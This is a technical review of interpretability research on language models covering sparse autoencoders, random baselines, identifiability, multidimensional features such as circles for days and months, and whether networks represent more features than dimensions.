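A sparse reconstruction is evidence of sparse features only if data without such features can't be reconstructed as well. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared synthetic data in superposition with Gaussian noise of the same mean and standard deviation. At equal reconstruction quality, SAEs reconstructed the superposed data much more sparsely than the noise. They then passed both kinds of data through a small untrained network with a ReLU, and SAEs could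 reconstruct the two outputs almost equally sparsely. A sparse fit can therefore come from the network's architecture even when the input has no sparse features.

### Random dictionaries

Another control replaces part of the SAE with random numbers. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary SAE and three restricted versions on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They used 73,728 latents for 2,304 dimensions and an L0 of 160. In the first restricted version, the dictionary vectors were random and fixed. In the second, they could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the third, the encoder weights were random and fixed, while the dictionary and the activation thresholds were trained.

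The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reconstructs. The probing score is how accurately a single latent identifies a concept, where guessing gives 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing latents can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that people in Paris speak French.

| Score | Ordinary SAE | Dictionary kept near random start | Fixed random dictionary | Fixed random encoder |
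|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

They also measured automated interpretability. One language model described a latent from the passages that activated it most strongly, and another used the description to predict which of 100 passages activated the latent. The score is the share of correct predictions. The abstract reports 0.87 for the random baselines and 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. The detailed results give 0.88 for the dictionary kept near its random start. With the random encoder, only about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7.

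The closest matches therefore come from a dictionary that training could still change. Korznikov and colleagues argue that its vectors are effectively random, because the chance that a given feature direction lies within the permitted range of any starting point is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a vector can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature direction at right angles to that point, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Training could add a large component along a real feature to every dictionary vector. Even under the strictest limit they tried, a cosine of 0.95, that component can reach 0.31. The experiment shows that high scores do not require dictionary vectors that closely match the features, but not that the scores are the same when the dictionary contains no information about the features.

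Fixed random dictionaries test that stronger claim, and they do worse than ordinary SAEs. Across three layers from two models, ordinary SAEs explained significantly more variance than restricted versions in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

The gaps on probing are small because, among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) searched an SAE with about 131,000 latents for the ones that best separated the classes in labelled datasets. For a dataset about whether historical figures are male, it found a latent for references to women, which is relevant to the task. For some other datasets, the best latents had no apparent connection to the subject.

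Editing scores need similar care. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit with no effect would score about 0.5. On layer 19 of the Gemma model, ordinary SAEs scored 0.51 and fixed random dictionaries scored 0.49, so the test could hardly have distinguished a good dictionary from a bad one there.

On their task with names, Makelov and colleagues found that SAEs trained on sentences from the task gave much better control over the model's predictions than SAEs with fixed random dictionaries. SAEs trained on general web text did about as well as the random ones. They often needed changes to 32 or more latents for a noticeable effect, whereas the labelled dictionary needed one vector removed and one added.

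### Random networks

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs in the usual way, but on randomised versions of Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. In another, they did the same but kept the trained token embeddings. The third was the model before training. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so no token had a consistent representation.

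In the largest model, automated interpretability scores for the trained and randomised networks largely overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The randomised versions of the smallest model scored relatively low, so the test's ability to distinguish trained from randomised networks varies with model size.

The latents from trained and randomised networks did differ in content. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spread over different tokens. In the trained networks, the spread grew from layer to layer, and some latents responded to many different tokens that fitted one description. Latents from the randomised networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, such as "small" or "papers", in every layer. Such latents are easy to describe, which explains their high scores.

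The latents that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds in a randomly initialized network may correspond to real features of the input. Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of token directions, h = Wf, where the columns of W are the directions and f holds their values. Multiplying by a random matrix R gives Rh = (RW)f, which is a sum with the same values and new directions. An SAE can therefore find superposition that the network has only passed along from its input, so finding superposition is not evidence that training produced it.

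Trained networks have clearly done better than random ones in some comparisons. Heap and colleagues cite the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, for which automated interpretability distinguished trained from random networks, and a study of chess models, in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from the trained ones. They suggest that chess is harder for a random network because a useful concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the data the way a particular word is.

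### Why good reconstruction does not fix the directions

Even on a trained network, an SAE with low error may have the wrong directions. Mathematicians call the underlying question identifiability: do the activations determine a unique set of feature directions? Without further assumptions they do not. For any invertible n × n matrix A,

h = Wf = (WA⁻¹)(Af),

so a dictionary with directions WA⁻¹ and values Af produces exactly the same activations. The requirement that values be sparse rules out most choices of A, because Af usually has many nonzero entries. Whether it leaves only the true directions, up to their order and scale, depends on the data.

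*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which sparsity favours the wrong answer. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, and every input has one of each. A dictionary of six latents can reconstruct a blue square by adding "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine latents can have one for each combination, so only one is ever active. If the colour and shape directions have length 1 and are at right angles, the sparsity penalty for a blue square is 2λ with six latents and about 1.41λ with nine. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, so the one with nine latents has the lower loss, even if colour and shape are independent.

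Makelov and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity for names. A dictionary could have one vector per name, or it could have vectors that are each shared by two names, with every name equal to the sum of its two vectors. In the second case, the sums would be correct even though no single vector represented a name. Of the alternatives they considered, this arrangement most resembled what their SAEs had learned.

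Makelov and colleagues also built an artificial dataset on which a dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower loss than the two-latent description that a person would choose. Each data point in 100 dimensions is either μ or −μ, with equal probability, plus standard Gaussian noise. Since μ has length 2, the sign is recognisable more than 95 percent of the time, and one might hope for one latent per sign. The 1,000-latent dictionary was untrained, and its vectors were rescaled random data points. It had a lower total loss than the best two-latent solution at every penalty strength at which the two-latent solution was still meaningfully active. SAEs with many latents, trained on the same data, also learned solutions with many active latents.

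This result occurs because only 5 of the total variance of 104 lies along μ. Two latents on that line leave at least 95 percent of the variance unreconstructed, however well they identify the sign. The other latents lower the loss by reconstructing noise. The number of latents an SAE uses may therefore be weak evidence of how many features there are. The example does not refute superposition theory, because its data are not sparse sums of directions.

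SAEs can also miss the true directions even when the data follow the theory exactly. Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active at a time, independently of one another. They gave four kinds of SAE the correct number of latents and L0. When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of the directions. The other three explained about 67 percent of the variance, but almost none of their latents matched a true direction. For one of them, BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43 percent and the others 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common features.

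This test is hard because, by the width formula of Li and colleagues, a threshold would need about 840 dimensions to read such features reliably, even if their directions were known. In an easier case, Heap and colleagues used 512 features in 256 dimensions with about five active, for which the same formula gives about 140 dimensions. With a suitable penalty and enough latents, their SAEs recovered the directions almost perfectly. TopK's success in the harder test shows that the data contained enough information to find the directions when features were equally common. The other SAEs did not find them, and this failure was not visible in their explained variance.

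Features that occur together cause further errors. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), an SAE recovered four known features perfectly when they were independent, but mixed two of them when one appeared only alongside the other.

### Agreement between dictionaries

Different SAEs trained on the same layer learn dictionaries that only partly match, so either the activations don't determine a unique dictionary or SAEs don't find it. Some differences depend on the number of latents, called the width. In feature splitting, one latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several more specific latents in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, that split into three latents, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII characters.

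Leask and colleagues compared SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. They moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones and measured the change in reconstruction error. Latents whose cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, which means the smaller SAE had missed some information. More similar latents tended to increase the error, because the combined SAE represented the same information twice. Replacing the old latents instead of adding to them usually prevented this duplication.

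A small SAE could miss information even if a true set of features exists, because its dictionary may not have room for them all. But some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in the smaller one, as a latent for blue squares would resemble both "blue" and "square". Leask and colleagues investigated this by training a second SAE on the dictionary vectors of the first. It split a latent for Einstein into several parts, including ones for scientists, Germany and famous people. The latents of a large SAE are therefore often not the smallest meaningful units, and counting them does not give the number of features.

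An SAE may also split a feature because the feature has more than one dimension. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that an SAE must split such a feature to keep error low when it can activate fewer latents than the feature has dimensions. For example, if a feature's representation can lie anywhere on a circle and only one latent may be active, keeping the error below 5 percent of the radius takes 63 evenly spaced latents. If two may be active together, three latents spaced 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point exactly.

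The circle also shows that two dictionaries can span the same subspace with different directions. If we rotate the three latents by 60 degrees, each new direction has a cosine similarity of at most 0.5 with any old one, but both sets span the same plane and reconstruct every point exactly. If the data are spread evenly around the circle, the two sets also have the same average sparsity penalty. In that case, although the plane is a property of the activations, which set of directions training finds depends only on the random initialisation.

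Paulo and Belrose, cited by Korznikov and colleagues, found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points, or seeds, learn different features. Makelov and colleagues saw partial agreement for one attribute, the order of the two names. Their SAEs often split this two-valued attribute into ten or more latents with no clear meaning of their own. The latents from different seeds and different training sets were more similar than expected by chance, so the splitting was not purely random. Agreement between seeds is therefore useful evidence that a direction reflects the data, but it does not prove that the direction is a feature, because the same bias in the loss can produce the same error with different seeds.

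### Which stand-in can test which assumption

A useful test must be able to show that the assumption is false. For most assumptions, such a test needs labelled properties or tokens, with directions found by a method that does not itself impose the result. Labels cover only the properties that someone thought to include, so they can more easily show that an assumption fails for particular features than that it holds for all of them. Synthetic features can supplement these tests because they are known in advance, which makes it possible to measure how far a tool's output differs from the truth.

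SAE latents are most useful for questions that their design does not already settle, such as how directions overlap, and even then they need controls. Korznikov and colleagues found that many dictionary vectors were still close to their random starting points when reconstruction had nearly stopped improving. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so small overlaps in a dictionary may partly come from initialisation. Feature splitting can increase overlap by filling the dictionary with similar vectors.

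| Assumption | What an SAE imposes or biases | A test that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, one-dimensional directions | Each reconstruction is a sum of fixed vectors | Check whether vectors for separately labelled attributes add up to the activations, and whether swapping one changes only its attribute |
| More features than dimensions | The researcher sets the number of latents | Count the labelled properties or tokens that one decoder can recover from a layer |
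| Equal length | Every dictionary vector has length 1 | Measure token vectors, or average activation differences for labelled properties |
| Small overlap | Initialisation can lower overlaps and splitting can raise them | Compare overlaps between labelled or token directions with those of random vectors |
| Sparse activity | The penalty or budget determines L0 | Count labelled properties per input, which gives a minimum for k, or compare an SAE's fit with its fit to matched noise |
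| Independence | Latents can merge features that occur together | Measure how often labelled properties or tokens occur together in the data |
| Nonlinear readout | The encoder contains a ReLU or similar step | Compare linear and nonlinear decoders on known features, then check what the network's next layer does |

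## Are features single directions that add up?

The equation h = f_1 w_1 + … + f_n w_n rests on three assumptions about a trained network: features combine by addition, each feature occupies one dimension, and its direction w_i is the same on every input. One assumption can fail while the others hold. For example, if a feature needs two coordinates, its contribution becomes V_i f_i, where f_i is a pair of numbers and V_i is an m × 2 matrix, but the contributions of different features still add up. If w_i changes with the context, every activation vector may still be a sum of single directions, but a direction researchers find in one context may mean something else in another.

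People use the name "linear representation hypothesis" for different combinations of these claims. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) take it to mean that all representations lie along one-dimensional lines and that activations are sparse sums of them. They dispute only that all representations are one-dimensional.

### Some features or all of them

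Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, credit Lewis Smith with separating two versions of the hypothesis. In the weak version, networks represent some features as linear directions, and in the strong version they represent all features this way. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but no counterexample can refute the weak one, because its defenders can always reply that the feature was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to specify the model, the layer, the feature, the data and the permitted error.

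A claim that a network represents something linearly has to specify the features, because the same information can be linear under one description and not under another. Nanda and colleagues showed this with a network that had learned from records of Othello games. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones were right only 62 to 75 percent of the time, while probes trained to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's were right 99 percent of the time.

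One reason to doubt the strong version is that researchers search for linear directions and report the ones they find, so even a long list of successes is little evidence about features that such a search would miss. A system can also act on knowledge that it does not store explicitly. A chess program that chooses a move after a long search need not contain a variable for why the move is better, because the choice results from the whole search. A network might likewise move a knight correctly through many small rules of thumb, with no direction that represents the rule. Defenders can answer that the hypothesis covers only what a layer represents explicitly, but then a complete list of directions would not explain everything the network does.

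*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for standard transformer language models, but accepts that linear directions approximate some features well.

### What probing and steering show

Most of the support for linear directions comes from probing and steering. Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs and observing how the output changes. Studies listed by Lee and colleagues found linear directions for the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, and political perspective. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, raising the value of one SAE latent turned the model's answers towards the Golden Gate Bridge. Beaglehole and colleagues extracted linear representations of more than 500 concepts, according to *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*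 (2026). However, these were subspaces, which may have more than one dimension.

How well a single direction captures a feature depends on the feature and the layer. Merullo and colleagues found that two language models represented the relation between a country and its capital linearly, but not the relation between a company and its chief executive. The linear relations were those whose members often occur together in the training data. Agarwal and colleagues probed and steered for traits such as sycophancy and refusal, and both methods worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. The mathematical arguments for linear directions that Lee and colleagues review apply only to the last layer, so they do not explain why layer 15 worked best.

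A linear probe can succeed even when a feature has more than one dimension. Suppose a network represents a quantity t by the point (t, cos t, sin t). The probe can read t exactly from the first coordinate, but the points lie on a helix, and later layers may use the other two coordinates. Similarly, steering shows what happens when a researcher moves the activations along a vector, but it doesn't show that the network's own activations vary only along that vector.

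Neither method tests addition well, because each usually deals with one feature at a time. Swapping one of several attributes is a better test, and the edits that Makelov and colleagues made in GPT-2 Small usually passed it. Lee and colleagues also cite a test by Guo and colleagues, which found that embeddings combined attributes such as gender, age and occupation more additively than they would if the attributes were shuffled among the embeddings. This rules out chance but does not show that the addition is exact.

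### Circles for days and months

The best-known evidence against one-dimensional features concerns the days of the week and the months of the year. Engels and colleagues first needed a way to tell a genuinely two-dimensional feature from two one-dimensional features that happen to share a plane. They call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it meets one of two conditions:

- It splits into statistically independent parts, as latitude and longitude might.
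- It is a mixture of parts that are never active together, as separate features for breeds of dog would be.

Otherwise it is irreducible. Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so they measured degrees of both.

To find candidates, they grouped SAE dictionary vectors by cosine similarity. They then reconstructed the activations using only the latents in one group and plotted the results along their principal components, the directions in which the points vary most. In layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, days, months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the correct order. Days and months also formed ordered circles in the open model Mistral 7B. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component measured overall intensity, which set the radius, so the full shape was closer to a cone. When they ranked 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents by a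 combined irreducibility score, days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th.

A circle in a plot may play no part in the model's computation, so Engels and colleagues looked for tasks that would require the circle. They asked models questions such as which day is two days from Monday, or which month is four months from January. The table shows how many questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | Days (49 questions) | Months (144 questions) |
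|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Average for random guessing | 7 | 12 |

They then edited the circle in the two models that could do the tasks. They reduced the activations at the word for the starting day to five principal components and fitted a linear map from these that sent day a to the point (cos 2πa/7, sin 2πa/7). They moved this point to the position of a different day and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all questions. In early layers, this edit shifted the model's answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations with those from a question about the other day. It usually worked better than replacing all five components and leaving the rest unchanged. Two dimensions therefore carry nearly all the information about the starting day that these models use in the task.

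GPT-2 has the same kind of circles but answers at about chance level, so its circles are evidence about the geometry of its representations but don't show that the model uses them. Engels and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition of irreducibility is purely statistical and that they do not know why they found so few other interpretable features with several dimensions. Such features may be rare, they may have more than two dimensions, or the grouping method may miss them.

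### Other descriptions of the circle

These circles are consistent with features adding up. A point on a circle is cos θ times one vector plus sin θ times another, so it adds to h just as two one-dimensional features would. Engels and colleagues count the circle as one feature because cos θ and sin θ depend on each other.

Prieto and colleagues would call the sine and cosine value-coding features, meaning numbers that a linear readout can recover. They trained a small network to predict the direction from one American city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so the data contained no correlations between cities that could produce a map. Linear probes still recovered the coordinates of cities they had not been trained on, with an R² of 0.98. The network's accuracy fell from 98 percent to 93 percent when only the coordinate directions were kept, and to 22 percent when those directions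 were removed.

Prieto and colleagues propose a different explanation for the circle of months. It may consist of twelve presence-coding features, each indicating whether one month is present. January appears in text with February and December more often than with August, and a network that uses these correlations gives neighbouring months similar directions. In their small model, the months formed a circle, but a linear decoder could still recover each month separately.

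If the rate at which two months occur together depends only on how far apart they are in the year, the 12 × 12 table of these rates has sine and cosine waves as its eigenvectors. The lowest-frequency pair of waves places the months in order around a circle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) uses this to predict the arrangement of months in word vectors trained on 17 million tokens of Wikipedia, and the prediction fits closely. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) proves similar results for word vectors and finds that they carry over to larger language models.

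The editing experiments are consistent with both descriptions. Engels and colleagues also moved the point to many positions inside and outside the circle, and Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. They took this as a sign that the model uses the circle as one two-dimensional representation. But the same pattern would also appear if later layers read the point along seven separate day directions of equal length and output the day with the largest reading. At radius r and angle θ, the reading for a day at angle θ_i is r cos(θ − θ_i), so the day nearest in angle has the largest reading whatever the radius.

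Even if correlations explain the circle, the superposition hypothesis does not describe the order of the days around it. According to the hypothesis, directions overlap because space is limited, and the total interference on a feature matters, but not which other features cause it. If we shuffle the seven day directions among the days, the lengths and the set of overlaps stay the same, so the hypothesis gives no reason to prefer either arrangement. In the original order, however, moving two days ahead is a rotation by about 103 degrees from any starting day, and after most shuffles no single rotation does this. If a full table of correlations determines the overlaps, it also determines the arrangement up to a rotation or reflection. But then the correlations explain the geometry, and limited space explains only why the directions overlap at all.

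### Curves and the latents that cover them

In a larger example, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not letters, so it must work out how many characters the current line already contains.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each count of characters in a line, from 1 to 150, and found that the averages form a twisting curve, with 95 percent of their variance in six dimensions. A linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, but this accuracy does not establish that the count is represented along a single direction. In one test, a line of 42 characters had a limit of 50, so the next word, "aluminum", did not fit. Replacing the average vector for 42 with the vector for another count, within those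 six dimensions, was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break. Removing the six dimensions increased the model's errors substantially only where a line break came next.

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why one dimension would not be enough. On a single line, 150 counts would have to be either very close together or spread over a huge range of lengths. A single dimension also makes it hard to compare the count with the line width, because the product of two numbers grows with both and does not peak when they are equal. On a circle, the inner product of two points is the cosine of the angle between them, which is largest when the points match. The model uses a related method, in which some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, rotate the curves for the count and the width so that they line up when the count is slightly below the width.

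Addition still works in this example. Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word occupy nearly orthogonal subspaces. When the two vectors are added, a flat boundary separates the sums for words that fit from the sums for words that do not.

The same curve can also be described with one-dimensional features. Gurnee and colleagues found ten latents that respond to overlapping ranges of the count, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65, with about two active at a time. Their weighted sums follow the curve closely. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call this tiling, where different latents cover different parts of a manifold (here, a smooth curve or surface). In the alternative, spanning, the same small group of latents is active everywhere on the manifold, and their values give the position.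 Spanning would show the manifold's dimensions more directly. Bhalla and colleagues prove that an idealised sparse decoder achieves spanning for a manifold in a d-dimensional subspace if d dictionary vectors span that subspace, the coherence is below 1/(2d − 1) (about 0.09 for six dimensions), and the reconstruction error is small.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and examined concepts such as days, colours, temperatures and years. Reconstructing a concept's manifold as well as the full SAE did took many more latents than the manifold had dimensions. In most SAEs, some of the latents for years responded to the final digit, so they were active once every ten years, and others responded to the decade. Many latents also overlapped and repeated the same information, so they did not tile the manifold cleanly. The researchers call this mixed state "dilution".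 A latent that responds to one decade may therefore be part of a larger representation, and it has a single direction because of the SAE's design.

It is hard to tell which latents belong to the same manifold. Bhalla and colleagues took three latents from each of three manifolds and compared ways of grouping them. Measures of which latents are active together separated the manifolds, but cosine similarity between dictionary vectors did not. Engels and colleagues relied on cosine similarity, so their search may have missed other multidimensional features, although the test by Bhalla and colleagues was small.

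### Features that share a direction

Some networks store several features along the same direction and distinguish them by magnitude. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read one token at a time and update a single activation vector, to memorise and repeat up to nine tokens. They then edited that vector to try to replace individual tokens in the stored sequence. The table shows how often each kind of edit produced the intended sequence.

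| Assumption behind the edit | m = 48 | m = 64 | m = 128 | m = 256 | m = 512 | m = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each position has its own subspace | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Each pair of neighbouring tokens has its own subspace | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Each position has its own magnitude | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

In the smallest networks, only the edit based on magnitude works. A token has the same direction wherever it appears in the sequence, but its length depends on its position. Similarly, the digits 3, 7 and 5 can share one decimal number as 3 + 0.7 + 0.05 = 3.75, and to read the 7 one must first remove the 3. Thirty possible tokens and nine positions give 270 combinations, far more than 48 or 64 dimensions. The edit based on magnitude still works on larger networks, although they also have linear subspaces.

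Csordás and colleagues present this as a counterexample to the strong hypothesis. It contradicts the assumption that each feature has its own direction, so a linear readout isn't possible either. But it is consistent with features adding up, since their edit subtracts a scaled vector for the old token and adds one for the new token. Garg and colleagues distinguish representing features linearly from accessing them linearly. These small networks come close to representing features linearly, but don't allow linear access to them.

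Features would not add up if, for example, the vector for a blue square differed from the sum of the vectors for "blue" and "square". A researcher could make the sum match by adding a third feature for blue squares. With no limit on such additions, any finite set of activations can be written as sums of features, because each input could have its own feature. The claim that features add up is therefore testable only if the researcher fixes the list of features in advance.

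### Whether directions stay the same

The toy model has a fixed matrix W, so its feature directions cannot depend on context. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the direction for factuality also stays fixed in the language model Gemma 3 27B. They gave Gemma yes-or-no questions together with an answer and found a direction that separated true answers from false ones. When they told Gemma that it was "opposite day" and showed it examples of reversed answers, the true and false answers swapped places along this direction.

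The direction might have indicated only which answer the model was expected to give. Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted a new one, using examples both with and without the opposite-day instruction, so that it had to indicate truth in both cases. They then inserted a ready-made conversation in which the model appeared to claim consciousness. True and false answers to general science questions remained separate along the new direction, but true and false answers to questions about the model's consciousness switched sides. The model's own accuracy fell from 86 to 36 percent on the consciousness questions, but only from 99 to 95 percent on the general ones. A conversation about chakras had a similar effect, but science-fiction stories that the model had supposedly written at a user's request had a much smaller one.

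The meaning of the direction w_i may have changed during the conversation. Alternatively, w_i may always have meant something closer to "true according to the role the model is playing", in which case only the feature's value changed and the label "factuality" was wrong. The second explanation better fits the stable results for general questions and another test in which the representations switched back and forth as the model argued both sides. Lampinen and colleagues also favour a role-play explanation.

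Their steering results are harder to explain this way, because adding the same vector sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation. However, they steered the model before it answered and measured factuality at the answer, so these results do not show directly what happened to the factuality direction. They also tested few conversations. The effect was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of the model and almost absent in a 4-billion-parameter version.

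Directions can also change from one layer to the next, and *Representations in Motion* (2026) studies how. But an apparent change may come from the probe. When Engels and colleagues fitted a circle to the days of the week in layer 8 of Mistral and used it to edit layer 6, the edit had almost no effect. The plane they had found in layer 8 by grouping SAE latents worked well in both layers, so the network used much the same plane in both, and the fitted circle had missed it.

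## Do trained networks represent more features than they have dimensions?

In the strong case of superposition, a layer represents more features (n) than it has dimensions (m). To demonstrate this, a researcher must name more than m features of one layer and specify a readout that recovers each of them. Shi and colleagues define the packing degree as the size of the largest set of overlapping features that a single decoder of a stated kind can recover within a stated tolerance, divided by m. The strong case requires a packing degree above 1.

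The count must also not depend on how the investigator lists the features. Suppose a layer of 23 neurons gives each of 8 million people a different pattern of +1s and −1s, and only one person is ever present. The inner product of the activation vector with a person's pattern is 23 if that person is present and at most 21 otherwise, so subtracting 22 and applying a ReLU recovers 8 million features from 23 dimensions without error. But we can equally describe the layer as 23 yes-or-no properties with one neuron each and no superposition. We cannot decide between these descriptions using inputs that contain only one person. If two people were present and their patterns added up, the sum would be zero wherever the patterns differ, so a decoder could almost never tell which two they were.

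Combinations of features can also inflate a feature count. According to Shi and colleagues, Hänni and colleagues showed that a linear map can read from suitable random layers, with a small error, whether any given pair of input features is active. A thousand input features form 499,500 pairs, so a count of readable pairs could be enormous even in an untrained layer. Researchers therefore also need evidence that later layers use the features.

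### The number of things a model knows

The simplest argument for the strong case is that language models have learned about more things than they have neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) call it "evidently true" that there are more features than neurons. They point to the many compound words, facts and repeated phrases in internet text. They also suggest, without counting them, that GPT-3 has probably learned about more people than it has neurons (5 million).

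The comparison is stricter than necessary because it counts 5 million neurons across all the layers, while the strong case concerns one layer. The inference from the number of people to the number of features is weaker, because a model could represent 2,500 first names and 2,500 surnames along 5,000 orthogonal directions and combine them to cover 6.25 million full names.

Gurnee and colleagues answer that a model also stores facts about each person, and that these facts are not a sum of contributions from the parts of the name. Some nonlinear step must detect the combination and add the right information. This is a good reason to expect each neuron to help detect many names. However, the information the neurons add, such as a profession or a nationality, may be made up of far fewer features, which many people share. The argument makes the strong case plausible, but it does not show that any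 layer has a separate, recoverable direction for each person.

### Compound-word neurons

The same paper contains what its authors believed to be the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model. They studied neurons in the MLP layers of seven Pythia models, using sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that may use only a few neurons. MLP layers are the parts of a transformer that process each token position separately.

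One experiment used 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. For each compound, the researchers collected 2,000 short passages that ended with it and 8,000 that ended with a word pair sharing only its first or second word. They found many individual neurons whose activations separated the two groups almost perfectly. But in a wider sample of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

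For "social security", adding the activations of three such neurons separated the compound almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the sample. Each neuron also responded to other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but few of those phrases activated all three. A layer of 8,192 neurons, as in Pythia 1B, contains about 92 billion sets of three, so this scheme could represent far more phrases than there are neurons. It suits compound words particularly well because only one two-word phrase can end at a given token, so the model never has to read two at once.

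Two further observations supported this interpretation. Single neurons identified the compounds better than random combinations of neurons did, which is evidence against the features being merely rotated away from the neurons. Neurons in roughly the first quarter of the layers also tended to have large input weights and strongly negative biases, as an idealised model of superposition predicts.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledged that this evidence is limited. They write that superposition is a global phenomenon that "requires identifying more features than neurons to conclusively show", and they had identified only 21 compounds in layers of thousands of neurons. They also warned that a feature may need several neurons because it is composed of simpler features. For example, separate neurons for "living", "female" and "plays soccer" would together identify living female soccer players without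 any superposition. Researchers can detect when a feature is instead a union of simpler features, such as "athlete" made up of separate neurons for each sport, because those neurons rarely respond together. But the neurons for a conjunction, such as living female soccer players, do respond together, just as they would in superposition.

### Millions of latents

Researchers at Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, and researchers at OpenAI trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. These are some of the largest numbers in the literature, but the researchers chose them before training. According to the release notes for Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, many latents probably overlap, and 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features.

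The number of latents that are ever active also depends on how the SAE is trained, so it is not a reliable count of the network's features. About 12 million of the 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet were active. In the GPT-4 work, up to 90 percent of latents in large dictionaries were dead without countermeasures. An SAE trained on the same network with a better initialisation and an extra loss term had 16 million latents, of which only 7 percent were dead.

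The number of live latents in an SAE can be higher or lower than the number of features, because SAEs can split, combine or miss features.

### Polysemantic neurons with room to spare

Researchers originally proposed superposition to explain polysemantic neurons, which can result from a shortage of neurons. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed that they can also appear when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. An earlier report on this work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the mechanism in a small model.

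The model is close to the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. It computes ReLU(WᵀWf) without biases, but it has at least as many neurons as features (m ≥ n), and each training input contains exactly one feature, with value 1. Training also penalises the absolute values of the hidden activations, with strength λ. The loss is

L = Σ_i [ (1 − ‖w_i‖²)² + Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(⟨w_i, w_j⟩)² + λ Σ_a |W_ai| ],

where W_ai is the weight of feature i on neuron a. The first term favours directions of length 1, the second penalises positive overlaps, and the third favours directions that use few neurons. Training then proceeds as follows.

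1. Every feature starts with a small random weight on every neuron. By chance, one neuron has the largest weight for that feature.
2. The first term of the loss enlarges each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks all nonzero weights equally. Ignoring constant factors, a weight grows only if its absolute value exceeds λ/(1 − ‖w_i‖²). Large weights therefore grow at the expense of small ones.
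3. As the direction approaches length 1, this threshold rises and removes more weights, until the feature has only one neuron left. This is usually the neuron that had the largest weight at the start.
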